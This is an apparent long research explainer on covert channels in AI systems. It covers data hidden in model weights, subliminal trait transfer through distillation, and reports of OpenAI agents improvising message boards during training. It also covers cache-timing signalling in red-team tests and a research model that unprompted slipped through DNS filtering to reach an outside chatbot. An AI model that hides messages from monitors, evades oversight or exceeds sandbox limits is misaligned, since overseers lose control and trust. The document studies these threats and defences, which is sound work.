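Zhang and colleagues had reported 21 spare bits for the same small neural network. The second paper reports 19 because it used a stricter limit on damage, so the number of spare bits depends on how much damage is acceptable.

Accuracy usually stayed flat as more bits were replaced, then dropped suddenly. The LSTM scored about 78% with up to 24 bits replaced per weight, lost about four points at 25 and collapsed at 26. InceptionV3, an image network, is the main exception to the high counts. Its pretrained layers had only 14 spare bits per weight, but they were numerous enough to be the largest store in the study.

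In *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks*, Mei and Stamp (2025) ran a similar test on nine image networks trained to recognise a thousand kinds of object. They set the low-order bits to zero and found that between 18 and 24 of them were spare, again allowing a loss of about 1%. They wanted to save electricity by storing fewer bits, which would also remove the room for hidden data.

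Each of these studies measured accuracy on a single task. A language model has thousands of uses, so damage that doesn't show up in one test might be obvious in another.

### Large language models at lower precision

The 2023 figures don't apply directly to large language models, because developers commonly store these at 16 bits per weight or fewer. *LCT* (2026) describes a common 16-bit format, BF16, with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. It drops the last sixteen bits of the 32-bit format, which are most of the bits the earlier studies found to be spare. If the image networks Mei and Stamp tested are a fair guide, two to eight spare bits would remain in each weight. Two bits in each of eight billion weights would still make two gigabytes, but this is a rough extrapolation from much smaller models.

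Exponent bits are a poor place to hide data, although much of their capacity is unused. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) reports that the eight exponent bits in recent language models contain only about 2.6 bits of information, so software can shrink the files by about 30% without changing any weight. *ZipServ* (2026) found that the seven most common exponents covered over 95% of the weights in the models it examined. Writing arbitrary data into the exponents would make some weights enormously larger or smaller, which would ruin the model and be easy to see. The fraction bits already look almost random, so new data there is much less noticeable.

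Data can also be stored in the order of the weights. Ten books can be arranged on a shelf in about 3.6 million orders, so their order can carry nearly 22 bits. The units in a layer of a network can also be reordered without changing what the network computes, as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match. Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, calculate that Mistral 7B, a language model with about seven billion weights, can hold 714 kilobytes this way. They filled that space with an animated picture and recovered it intact. The altered model's most likely next word matched the original's at 98.7% of positions, and the differences came from rounding errors.

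This is about one part in 20,000 of the model's file. It is enough for a long document or a small program, but far less than the low-order bits would hold.

Rounding weights to fewer than 16 bits further reduces the room for hidden data but doesn't eliminate it. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes a way to put short signatures into language models after rounding and then check them layer by layer. A signature needs far fewer bits than a document, so this is weak evidence about how much hidden data a rounded file can hold.

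### One network inside another

The hidden data can also be a working model. In *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks*, Guo, Wu and Weinberger (2020) trained one set of weights to form two networks. The weights normally form a public network that does an ordinary task, but reordering them with a secret key produces a second network that does a different task. Hiding the second network doesn't make the file any bigger.

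The researchers tested this with ResNet50, an image network. It scored 94.5% when trained only to sort photographs into ten categories, and 75.1% when trained only on a set with a hundred categories. One set of weights trained for both jobs scored 94.3% and 75.2%. With four jobs at once, no score fell by more than about 0.6 points.

They assumed an inspector who has the weights, knows both tasks, understands how the method works and lacks only the key. This is a fairer test than assuming the inspector has never heard of the method, since a widely used method will not stay secret for long.

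The inspector can't try every arrangement of the weights to find one that does the secret task, because a single layer can have more than 10^152,000 arrangements. Guo and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a suitable arrangement exists is, in general, NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast method that works in every case and most computer scientists doubt that there is one. This doesn't prove that hidden networks are hard to find, because a problem that is very hard in its worst cases can still be easy in most of the cases that come up.

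A more practical difficulty is that a network with nothing hidden in it can test much like one that conceals a second network. The researchers took a network trained only on the hundred-category photographs and looked for an arrangement of its weights that would sort the ten-category ones. They found one that was right 90.6% of the time. A deliberately hidden network scored about 92.8% in a comparable version of the experiment, so an inspector would have to set the threshold in the narrow gap between those two scores.

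An inspector could also detect the main version of the method by counting its sets of normalisation numbers, because it stored an extra set for each hidden network. A version without the extra sets lost about half a percentage point of accuracy on the ten-category task.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Purified and Unified Steganographic Network*, later hid two networks inside one that removes noise from photographs. One hidden network puts secret pictures into ordinary ones and the other recovers them, so people could receive steganography tools without downloading anything that looks like one. In both papers the sender trains the carrier network, so someone who only has another developer's finished file would need to train it further to hide a network in it this way.

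### Watermarks, smuggled files and messages

Developers already watermark weights to show who owns a model, as *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes marking each user's copy with a separate key, so that the developer can trace a leaked copy to the person who received it.

Many such marks are hard to check. *SEAL* (2025) points out that many methods need access to the weights, but companies usually let customers send questions to a model without giving them the weights. An owner who suspects a rival of stealing a model may therefore be unable to look for the mark. Rounding the weights can also interfere with detection. *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a mark that works at 32 bits but stays hidden when the model runs at eight.

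A hidden watermark is not a covert channel, because the owner is entitled to put it there, but the same technique could serve either purpose. Guo and colleagues suggest that an owner could use a hidden network as a watermark and prove ownership by producing the key, but their main example is an industrial spy who hides a company's secret model inside one that the company is about to publish. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) deals with a different kind of theft, in which the weights leave through a model's answers and are the hidden data rather than the place where data is hidden.

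People can also smuggle malware in a model's weights. *EvilModel* (2021) showed that an image network could hold a large amount of malware with little loss of accuracy. Actual attackers have mostly used simpler methods, and Wood and Stringer say that they typically hide malicious code outside the weights. For example, *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports a scan of Hugging Face that confirmed 41 malicious models. One was presented as a language model with about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weight file was only 10.2 kilobytes and ran a command on the user's computer when loaded. People downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of the site's scanners flagged it.

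This preference makes sense because data hidden in the weights can't run on its own, so an attacker still needs a program on the victim's machine to extract it. An attacker who can already run a program there may not need the weights.

To pass a message between AI systems through weights, the sender would need permission to change a weight file or some way to replace it, and the receiver would need to read that file as data. Agents in ordinary use have neither kind of access. Running the model isn't enough to read the message, because the weights shape the model's output but don't appear in its context as numbers. The receiver would also have to know where to look and how to interpret what it found, and even copies of GPT-4 rarely settled on the same complex code in tests by Motwani and colleagues.

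Nobody has publicly reported a case of AI systems exchanging messages by hiding them in a model's weights. Agents have more opportunities to do this now that developers use them to train, convert and upload models. *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly* (Faisal, 2026) reports that agents edited another model's weights when researchers asked them to. The edits changed the model's behavior but did not leave a message for another agent. Training can also pass traits from one model to another without anyone reading the weights.

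An agent that can change a weight file can usually also leave an ordinary file, which takes much less effort. OpenAI's agents exchanged files through directory names without needing access to a model's weights. Hiding data in weights would be more useful if a model file were the only thing allowed to leave a protected network, or if the sender wanted to reach every machine that later loads the model. For now, developers have more reason to worry about package stores and shared folders.

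### Signatures and hashes

The easiest check is to confirm that the file hasn't changed. A hash is a short string calculated from a whole file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. A developer can publish a cryptographically signed hash of a weight file, so that anyone who downloads the file can check that it is unchanged and that the hash was signed with the developer's key.

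A signature check catches any alteration after signing, including one changed bit or two weights in the wrong order, even if nobody knows where data might be hidden. It misses whatever was in the file before the developer signed it. The industrial spy's model would pass, because the company itself would sign the file. A valid signature also doesn't help if an intruder has the signing key, or if an agent with permission to publish models can get its own altered files signed.

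Microsoft researchers want developers to examine weights as closely as code, according to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* (2026). Checking a file's hash is a good start, but it can only show that the file is unchanged, not that its contents are trustworthy.

### Comparison with a trusted copy

A mismatched hash doesn't show what changed, but an inspector with a trusted copy can compare the two files weight by weight and see where they differ. Wood and Stringer say this comparison would make their reordered weights trivial to detect.

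The comparison is much less informative when someone has changed the model for a legitimate reason. Further training can alter a large share of the weights, so an inspector will find differences throughout the file that have nothing to do with hidden data. The inspector can instead compare what happens inside the two models when they process the same text. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) did this with five language models that researchers had trained to hide information in their answers. For one group of altered models, each of the paper's two tests missed some cases, but together they caught them all. That experiment looked for changed behaviour, but a file stored in spare bits may barely affect behaviour.

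A trusted copy also has to deserve its name. If the hidden data were already in it, the two files would match perfectly.

### Tests on the weights themselves

An inspector with no earlier copy of the model can check its weights for unusual statistics. Foundjem and colleagues mention Model X-Ray, a detector that learns from a few examples to recognise data hidden in low-order bits. Li and colleagues compared the distribution of weights in their carrier network with that of a clean one, but they note that nearly all existing steganalysis tools were made for media such as images.

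These tests can catch crude changes, such as implausible exponents. They are less reliable for the fraction bits, because encrypted data look random and so do most of the bits they replace. A test that counts how often each value occurs can't detect reordering, because reordering moves the values without changing them. Wood and Stringer conclude that someone without a trusted copy can't rely on detection. A test may also flag a legitimate watermark, and the inspector would have to find out who put it there.

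### Rounding and other ways to clean a file

A developer who can't tell whether a model file contains hidden data can still try to destroy any that is there. Foundjem and colleagues compared several ways to do this on four small transformers with 32-bit weights. They hid data in 19 bits of each weight, then measured what percentage of the hidden bits were still correct after each treatment. Random guessing would get 50% of the bits right, so a result of 50% means that none of the message is left.

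| Treatment | Hidden bits still correct |
|---|---|
| Replacing all 19 low-order bits | 50% |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 50% |
| A short period of further training | 55% |
| Adding random noise | 69% |
| Altering selected weights | 90% |
| Flipping some bits at random | 97% |

Each of these treatments changed average accuracy by less than 1%. The two that worked best removed all the detail in which the data were stored, whereas noise and random flips left much of it in place. Further training worked almost as well, but 55% is still slightly better than guessing, and a slight advantage can add up over millions of weights.

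Rounding is attractive because many developers already do it to make models smaller and cheaper to run. In tests by Wood and Stringer, a mild form of 8-bit rounding left a language model's most likely next word unchanged at about 98% of positions, though another 8-bit method did so at only 93–95%. Rounding also destroys data stored by their own reordering method. For developers who want to keep full precision, they recommend shuffling the weights into a new random order without changing what the model does. Their version of shuffling moves every weight in a language model, compared with about 60% for an earlier version, but developers have to adapt theirs to each new type of network.

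These treatments don't remove data that don't depend on the fine detail or order of the weights. Some watermarks are designed to survive rounding, and a hidden message could be built the same way, though it would hold less data. Foundjem and colleagues also exclude data in higher-order bits, in the labels stored beside the weights, and in program code that comes with the file.

Cleaning a model's weights does not prevent someone from hiding new data in them afterwards. Cleaning also changes the file's hash, so the developer has to sign the cleaned version before passing it on. Otherwise, the next user cannot tell whether it is still clean.

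## Traits and habits passed on through training

Training also changes a model's weights, and it can give the model traits that the developer neither wanted nor noticed. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained a second copy of the model on those lists, that copy also developed a preference for owls. They called this subliminal learning.

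### How a liking for owls travels in numbers

The experiment is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher.

1. Researchers give a language model a standing instruction such as "You love owls." This copy is the teacher.
2. They ask the teacher to continue thousands of short sequences of numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
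4. They train a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on what is left. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student, in many different wordings, to name its favourite animal.

The effect can be very large, even though someone reading all the training data would find nothing about animals. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained two student models on the same number of lists, about 25,800, from a teacher model that favoured cats. The student given ordinary training, which can change every weight, named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. The other was trained with a method that uses less compute and allows only very simple changes to the weights, and it named the cat 87% of the time.

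Training on numbers might itself change a student's preferences, whatever the teacher's traits. To check this, researchers train another student on data from a teacher without the trait. They have used this check for traits other than favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills and conditional habits can pass on in the same way.

| What the teacher did | What it wrote for the student | Student after training | Comparison |
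|---|---|---|---|
| Counted letters in lists of words | Answers to unrelated instructions | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |
| Replied in French if a prompt contained a woman's name | Number lists | French in 23.5% of such replies | 0% with men's names |
| Cheated in a chess game it could win no other way | Number lists | Tried to cheat in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

The controls are evidence that the traits came from the teacher. In an earlier version of the letter-counting test, a student that learned from the untrained model's answers to the same instructions scored 26.6%, no better than before training. In the chess test, students of teachers without the cheating trait tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

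In the French and chess tests, however, the students also learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to other possible next tokens. These probabilities contain much more information than the numbers alone. A company distilling its own model has them, but somebody who finds the text online doesn't. In a harder test, the teacher had learned an arbitrary mathematical function. A student with the probabilities learned part of the function, while a student with only the text learned to answer with four whole numbers but did no better than guessing the average.

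### The theorem about a small training step

Cloud and colleagues also proved that imitation can make a student more like its teacher even when the training data are unrelated to the trait. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) restates the core of the argument, which assumes that the teacher acquired its trait through training and that teacher and student started from the same or nearly the same weights.

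Let Δ be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights. On the data that the student will imitate, this changes the teacher's outputs by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. One small step of training towards those outputs then changes the student's weights by

δ = η JᵀJΔ,

where η is a small positive number. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

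Δ · δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's. It points partly in the same direction whenever the trait has changed the outputs at all. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small training step, the student's step also makes the student slightly better, or at least no worse, at what the teacher was learning. The calculation doesn't depend on what the data are about.

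Suppose a model has only two weights, and the teacher's training raised the first by 0.3 and the second by 0.4. If the teacher's number lists depend only on the first weight, a training step on those lists raises the student's first weight and leaves the second unchanged. The student moves partly towards the teacher, but it won't pick up anything that depends only on the second weight.

The proof covers a single training step, but real training takes thousands. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) followed a whole training run of a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to read digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and was trained only to match the teacher's three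 extra outputs on images of random noise. It then read 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

The student's steps pointed slightly towards better digit reading 78% of the time. Their average alignment with that direction was 0.0075, where 1 means exactly the same direction. When the researchers removed this alignment from every step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the three meaningless outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the theorem's mechanism explains the whole run, at least in this network. The results varied between runs, from 26% to 76%.

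Sharing a teacher's starting weights isn't enough for a student to pick up a trait if the training data contain too little information about it. Zhang and Chen trained teachers to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students to imitate only the teachers' responses to handwritten digits. Standard image networks passed on almost none of the confusion, while a very small, simple network passed on about 41% and a simulated quantum network about 95%. The theorem gives only the direction of a first training step, so it doesn't guarantee that a trait will transfer.

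### Why most transfer fails between different models

The theorem's main assumption is that the student and teacher start from the same weights. If they don't, their outputs differ mostly because the models were different from the start, and only slightly because of the trait. Models with different designs may not even have corresponding weights. Cloud and colleagues found that a liking for owls passed between models with the same base but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

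Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation that also covers teachers given their trait by an instruction. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour in a particular way. The instruction "You love cats" acts much like such a vector. It shifts the teacher's internal activity whatever the teacher is writing, which slightly changes the digits it picks when it writes numbers. A student with the same internal layout can match those digits by learning the same shift, which also affects its answers about animals.

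They tested this by removing the vector from a teacher that still had its instruction, and nearly all of the effect disappeared. Resetting the corresponding part of a trained student's activity removed more than half of its new preference. A vector from OLMo also made a Qwen model's number lists harder for OLMo to predict. The same animal therefore affects the numbers differently in different models, so a student based on a different model from its teacher has no matching shift to learn.

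Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different models using number lists. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect that didn't depend on which model wrote the data or which one learned from it. But its data were ordinary written answers, and Feng and colleagues cite later work in which people and AI judges could often find faint traces of the preference in them. A different model could learn from those traces as it would from any other text, so this result doesn't show that number lists carry traits between unrelated models.

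### What follow-up studies disagree about

An early explanation was that some tokens are linked inside a model, so that making "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely. Simon Schrodi and colleagues later found that the effect occurs even without such linked tokens. They traced it to the rare places in a list where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. Neither account explains how a student trained on those numbers comes to prefer the animal, a question Blank and colleagues tried to answer.

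Their explanation works well for simple preferences, but probably not for everything that can be passed on. The best steering vector that Dubiński and colleagues found for counting letters raised accuracy only to 48.8%, compared with 59.8% for the student. On the mathematical function, a vector did as well as the student on familiar kinds of input but much worse on unfamiliar ones. These students had apparently learned more than a single fixed shift.

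Researchers also dispute whether the effect is robust enough to matter. Most of the experiments used LoRA, which takes less compute than full training because it leaves the original weights alone and learns a small set of additions. The rank of a LoRA limits how complicated those additions can be. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when training could change every weight. They concluded that the effect was a fragile by-product of LoRA.

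Feng and colleagues reject this conclusion. Nief and colleagues had trained every rank at the same speed, but low ranks learn best at higher speeds. When Feng and colleagues adjusted the speed for each rank, the lowest ranks passed on traits most strongly. Training that could change every weight also passed on traits when they supplied 500,000 different examples. Repeating 10,000 examples up to forty times worked much less well, which suggests that traits pass on only when the student cannot rely on memorising its data.

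The amount of data may also explain why studies disagree about which training algorithms allow transfer. Blank and colleagues found that transfer needs an algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, but Nief and colleagues got it with a plain algorithm that doesn't. According to Feng and colleagues, the plain algorithm works if there are enough different examples. They seem to be right that LoRA isn't necessary. But they reported each student at the training speed that gave it the strongest preference, so their percentages show how strong the effect can be, not how strong it usually is.

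Nief and colleagues' other main finding, which doesn't depend on rank, is that a student can show a trait mostly under the instruction used in its training. They trained a student to like wolves under an instruction that began "You are ChatGPT". In one version, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same instruction, 13% with no instruction, and 0.9% under one that called it Qwen. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. A developer who tests a student only under other instructions could therefore miss a trait that appears in use.

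### Countermeasures

Filtering out mentions of a trait can't remove it from data that never mention it. Changing the data might work better, but the evidence conflicts. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal, while *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites others in which traits survived faithful paraphrases. Both findings could be true of different kinds of text, but a developer couldn't rely on paraphrasing without first testing it on the data they plan to use.

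Using a teacher and a student with different base models is safer. But distillation often works better when the student starts from weights derived from the teacher's, so developers have a reason to choose the setup in which traits pass on most easily.

Other methods are applied during training. Liminal training keeps a student close to its original behaviour early on, then gradually loosens this constraint. It had worked in small language models, but in Kitkana and Arora's digit network it lowered the student's accuracy only from 55% to 49%, because the student caught up once the constraint weakened. Feng and colleagues found that penalising large changes to the weights strengthened transfer, perhaps because a general liking for cats is a simpler change than many small adjustments to particular numbers.

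Restraining one particular trait works better. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and Fan (2026) limited how far a student model could move in the direction of a trait they had already identified. This cut the rate of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task. Another method, inoculation prompting, asks for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model doesn't adopt it generally. According to *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), its success can depend on how precisely the request names the trait. Both methods are of little use against a trait that nobody suspects.

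*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents STIFLE, a method that needs no prior knowledge of the trait. It assumes that the teacher expresses the trait consistently across tasks, which may not be true of a conditional habit such as answering in French after a woman's name. The researchers tested it on only one small model, with one LoRA rank.

Checking each dataset separately can also miss harmful effects that appear when datasets are combined. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, trained a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks. It gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about the same as before training, so testing the cheating examples alone would have suggested they were nearly harmless. When they added enough clean examples to make up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 16% under the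 instruction that had accompanied the cheating, but stayed the same under an ordinary instruction.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said it would filter synthetic data more strictly and extend its alignment tests to models it uses only internally or as teachers. Testing the teachers may help more than filtering, because an unwanted trait might be visible in a teacher's behaviour even when the number lists it generates show no sign of the trait.

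### What OpenAI's agents learned in training

OpenAI's models learned to improvise communication more directly, through reinforcement learning on their own attempts at tasks. This training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. If an agent submits an answer it got from another agent and scores well, training reinforces the whole sequence of steps, including the message.

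Suppose agents make 10,000 attempts and use a message board in 100 of them. Half of those 100 succeed, compared with a fifth of the rest. Attempts that use the board then make up 1% of all attempts but about 2.5% of successful ones (50 out of 2,030), so training strengthens the habit of using it even though no grader knows the board exists.

After the incident, OpenAI looked for this by running monitors over the reasoning its agents had written during earlier training. In rare cases, agents had used improvised channels even when their official collaboration tool was switched off, for instance by putting questions and answers into web addresses on a shared page. OpenAI says training then reinforced this behaviour. Serious cases rose sharply while the overall rate stayed roughly flat, and the rise came from one run that contributed to the model behind the attack.

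The habit's overall rate didn't rise even though training reinforced it, plausibly because most improvised messages didn't help anyone. A note that nobody answers gets no reward, but a shared answer can turn a failure into a success, so training would favour the serious form in particular. OpenAI plotted the serious cases on a magnified scale, which suggests that they remained a small part of the total.

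These data have several weaknesses. They describe one training run and come only from OpenAI, because the outside investigators concentrated on 7–13 July, according to METR (2026). OpenAI had also tuned its monitors to find kinds of behaviour it already knew about from the incident. A monitor that reads agents' reasoning could miss messages the agents didn't discuss there.

### From one message board to the next

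When OpenAI rebuilt the package store in early July, it erased the first board's notes, but the research model retained whatever it had learned from writing and reading them in training. Agents running on that model built the second board within days.

The July agents could have benefited from this without remembering the old board. They wrote their messages in directory names instead of files, so they weren't just repeating the old method. A more general habit would have been enough, such as checking for other agents nearby when a task goes badly, or treating any place that accepts text as somewhere to leave a note. Training can strengthen such habits across many tasks, and every new instance then starts with them.

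OpenAI says the reinforcement "likely" made the idea more evident to the agents. This is a reasonable inference and fits the order of events, but nobody has published a test of it. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, giving only one access to a message board, then give both a fresh store and compare how often each begins to leave notes. Without such a test, it is hard to rule out that any sufficiently capable model would have done the same when stuck on a hard task with access to a store that showed signs of other agents.

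The origin of the habit is even less certain. OpenAI traces it to training with the official collaboration tool, but the habit could have started from notes that agents left for themselves, without that training.

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it, treating the weights as a possible carrier. This was sensible whichever explanation is right, because clearing a store does not change what a model has already learned.

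The agents' transcripts contained open attempts to communicate, and training rewarded some of them, so none of this requires subliminal learning. Subliminal learning would be involved if, for instance, a student with the same base model learned to improvise message boards from the agents' answers to unrelated questions, but nobody has reported such a case.

### Whether a channel needs a sender

The owl-loving teacher doesn't try to tell the student anything, and the student doesn't try to find out. Is this a covert channel? The case for saying so is as follows:

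1. The student acquires information about the teacher, namely which animal it likes.
2. The information travels through number lists, which nobody meant to carry it.
3. The developer tried to keep it out by discarding everything except numbers.
4. The Orange Book's definition covers any channel that a process *can* exploit, whether or not one has done so.

Once researchers have shown that subliminal learning can pass on a trait, someone could deliberately choose a trait to pass on. Nief and colleagues raise the possibility that malicious people could use subliminal learning as a steganographic channel, although they consider it an unstable one.

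On the other hand, Shirey's definition requires two cooperating entities, and the teacher and student don't cooperate. The teacher follows an instruction to write numbers, and the developer chooses what the student learns from. The student also gains only a new preference, with no message about owls that it could read or answer.

Traits can also change during transfer. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that similar traits tend to pass on together, and that a student may pick up a neighbouring trait more strongly than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that likes one shade of blue might produce a student that prefers another. A sender could work around this by choosing traits that are easy to tell apart, but in the ordinary case these changes make the transfer look more like a side effect than a message.

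*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) describes a preliminary experiment without a teacher model. The researchers trained models on lists of random numbers but had the training ignore certain ones, and this changed which animal the models named as their favourite. A model can therefore acquire a preference from numbers that no other model wrote. But the researchers had chosen which numbers to leave out with a particular animal in mind, so their selection carried information that the numbers themselves did not, and could have been used to send someone the animal's name.

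Subliminal learning is best described as a side channel, unless somebody deliberately uses it to pass something on. The steganographic gap doesn't help to distinguish deliberate from unintended transmission, because a list of numbers may be useless to a reader until somebody trains a model on it.

Agents exchanged notes through a covert channel during training, but they weren't writing to the model's future instances. Those instances picked up the habit of building message boards through OpenAI's training process, which the company built to carry behaviour from past attempts into future ones.

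This still arguably resembles Lampson's legitimate channel, the customer's bill with extra information in it, since training also carried something that OpenAI didn't want. In Lampson's example, however, the program adds the information on purpose. A much closer match would be an agent that deliberately behaved in a certain way so that training would pass the behaviour on. OpenAI's published findings describe agents trying to finish their tasks, so the habit looks like ordinary learning of something undesirable.

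## Signals through shared hardware

Two agents that share no store and run on different weights may still share a processor. Companies put many programs on one machine because most programs leave it idle much of the time. The programs compete for the same cache, memory, disk and processor time, so each one's work slightly changes how fast the others run. If one program deliberately varies its use of a resource and another measures the resulting change in speed, they have a timing channel.

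The overloaded machine in Lampson's 1973 paper was such a channel. A processor cache can work the same way on a much shorter timescale. It holds only a little data, so one program's activity can push out what another was using. The second program then has to wait for the slower main memory, and it can detect this delay even though the delay is too short for a person to notice.

Access rules don't help much against signalling through shared hardware, because no permission setting covers slowing down another system. Two systems with separate permissions may still share hardware, and each can detect the slowdown when the other uses it.

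### What OpenAI's agents did

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI published the results of tests in which its models attacked its own training systems. In the cache experiment, researchers asked two agents with no network link and no shared writable file to exchange secrets invented for the test. One agent changed what the cache held, and the other recovered the message from differences in speed.

The tests revealed other channels, according to *Agent是关不住的* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. In one, an agent alternated between using a storage device heavily and idling, and a second agent noticed its own storage slow down and recover. An agent compared the idea to an acoustic modem, an old device that sent data down a telephone line as sound. Another used competition for processor time between tasks inside the same container. This is less surprising, because a container is a weaker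 barrier than a microVM.

The last channel used a cache of TLS certificates, the files websites use to prove their identity. OpenAI keeps this cache in its offline web system, a stored copy of part of the web where agents practise browsing. The cache is part of a software service, not hardware, so moving the agents to different machines wouldn't close the channel if both still used the same service.

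Antipov (2026) reports in *Изолированные ИИ научились переговариваться через кеш CPU. OpenAI раскрыла опасный эксперимент* that most of these channels were slow and hard to use. 虎嗅网 and 机器之心 both describe the tests at length, but neither gives a transfer rate, an error rate or a number of attempts. Their readers therefore can't tell how long the cache would take to carry a password or how many tries the agents needed. 虎嗅网 adds that OpenAI did not disclose the encoding, so the code in its worked example is a guess.

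### What the researchers asked for and supplied

The researchers instructed the agents to communicate. 虎嗅网 lists three goals that the researchers set: get a request out to an external server that the company controlled, cross internal boundaries to reach resources, and exchange information with agents in other sandboxes. The researchers organised the models into teams that could divide up the search and build on one another's findings. They also gave the models the infrastructure's source code, configuration details and material on possible weaknesses.

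The work took place on copies of the research environment. The cloud provider helped supervise it, and OpenAI had checks to pause a run that went too far. The campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens, including those spent on attempts to break out of virtual machines and reach the internet. According to 机器之心, the attacking models included GPT-6 Astra Cyber, which OpenAI had not yet released, and an internal frontier model.

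In most of the communication tests, the agents received a named channel or a ready-made code. 机器之心 describes one exception, in which they received only a broad list of weaknesses. They used it to build a channel, agreed on an encoding and exchanged the information. This is the best evidence that the agents could do much of the engineering themselves.

The evidence would be stronger if the accounts explained how the agents agreed on the encoding. Simmons's prisoners had to agree on their code before the arrest, and two agents in sealed sandboxes have the same problem. If these agents were teammates who could talk freely beforehand, the test shows little about agents that have never been in contact.

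Giving an attacker this much help makes sense when the aim is to test a barrier. A company can't count on its source code staying secret, and if well-informed agents fail to get a message through, less informed ones probably will too. Success is harder to interpret because it shows that a capable agent can use a gap in the barrier, but not how likely an ordinary agent would be to find it.

Pinheiro (2026), in *AI Covert Communication Channels*, distinguishes between inventing a code, discovering a channel and exploiting a known channel. He places the 2026 results mainly in the last group. That seems right, since researchers had known for years that programs can signal through a cache.

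### What the press got wrong

Several news reports gave the impression that the agents had started communicating on their own. In *OpenAI Tightens Ai Agents Hidden Communication In Cpu Cache*, Reed (2026) writes that the communication "emerged during red-teaming" (attacking one's own systems to test them) and never mentions that researchers had requested it. His opening sentence can even be read to mean that one group of agents had discovered another communicating.

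Other coverage has misleading headlines. Antipov's headline says that isolated AIs "learned" to talk through the cache, but the article explains that researchers had told them to pass on the secrets. The Tom's Hardware headline, *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, also omits the instruction, though the text includes the words "when asked".

Trent (2026) wrongly states in *Security Check-in Quick Hits* that an agent "escapes via cache timing". Agents did escape from microVMs during the campaign, but they did so by exploiting software flaws. The cache carried a message between two agents, neither of which escaped. Patching all of those flaws would have stopped the escapes but left the cache channel open.

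OpenAI recently had a case of unprompted behaviour, though it didn't involve processor caches. On 20 September, a research model was doing an ordinary training task, which was to identify a person from clues in a blog. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the service that translates website names into addresses, and used it to reach a chatbot outside the company. It asked for the capital of France and got the answer "Paris". Antipov reports that an alarm went off about 12 minutes later and that a reviewer confirmed it within another three minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until staff ended it about two and a half hours later.

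Reed presents this incident as one of OpenAI's "earlier red-teaming results", which makes it look like part of a test when it was spontaneous. His article also makes a requested result look spontaneous. Only the September incident is evidence of what a stuck model may try when nobody has asked it to. None of these accounts describes an agent that turned to a hardware channel unprompted.

That is probably rare, because a hardware channel, unlike a note in a package store, needs a sender and a receiver running at the same time on the same machine, and agents normally don't choose their machine. If a company runs 5,000 agents, 20 to a machine, the chance that two particular agents share a machine is about 0.4%. An agent willing to signal to any other agent has 19 neighbours, but at least one of them would have to be listening for the signal.

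These obstacles matter less as companies close the easier channels. OpenAI's agents switched from communicating through files to communicating through directory names after a repair. Agents that lost every shared store would have only the harder channels left.

### Clouds, graphics processors and heat

Researchers began measuring such channels on commercial cloud machines soon after companies started renting them out. Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009), in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, placed two virtual machines on the same physical computer in Amazon's cloud and sent about 0.2 bits a second between them through the cache. Wu, Xu and Wang (2012), in *Whispers in the Hyper-space*, reached more than 100 bits a second on the same service through the connection between processor and memory.

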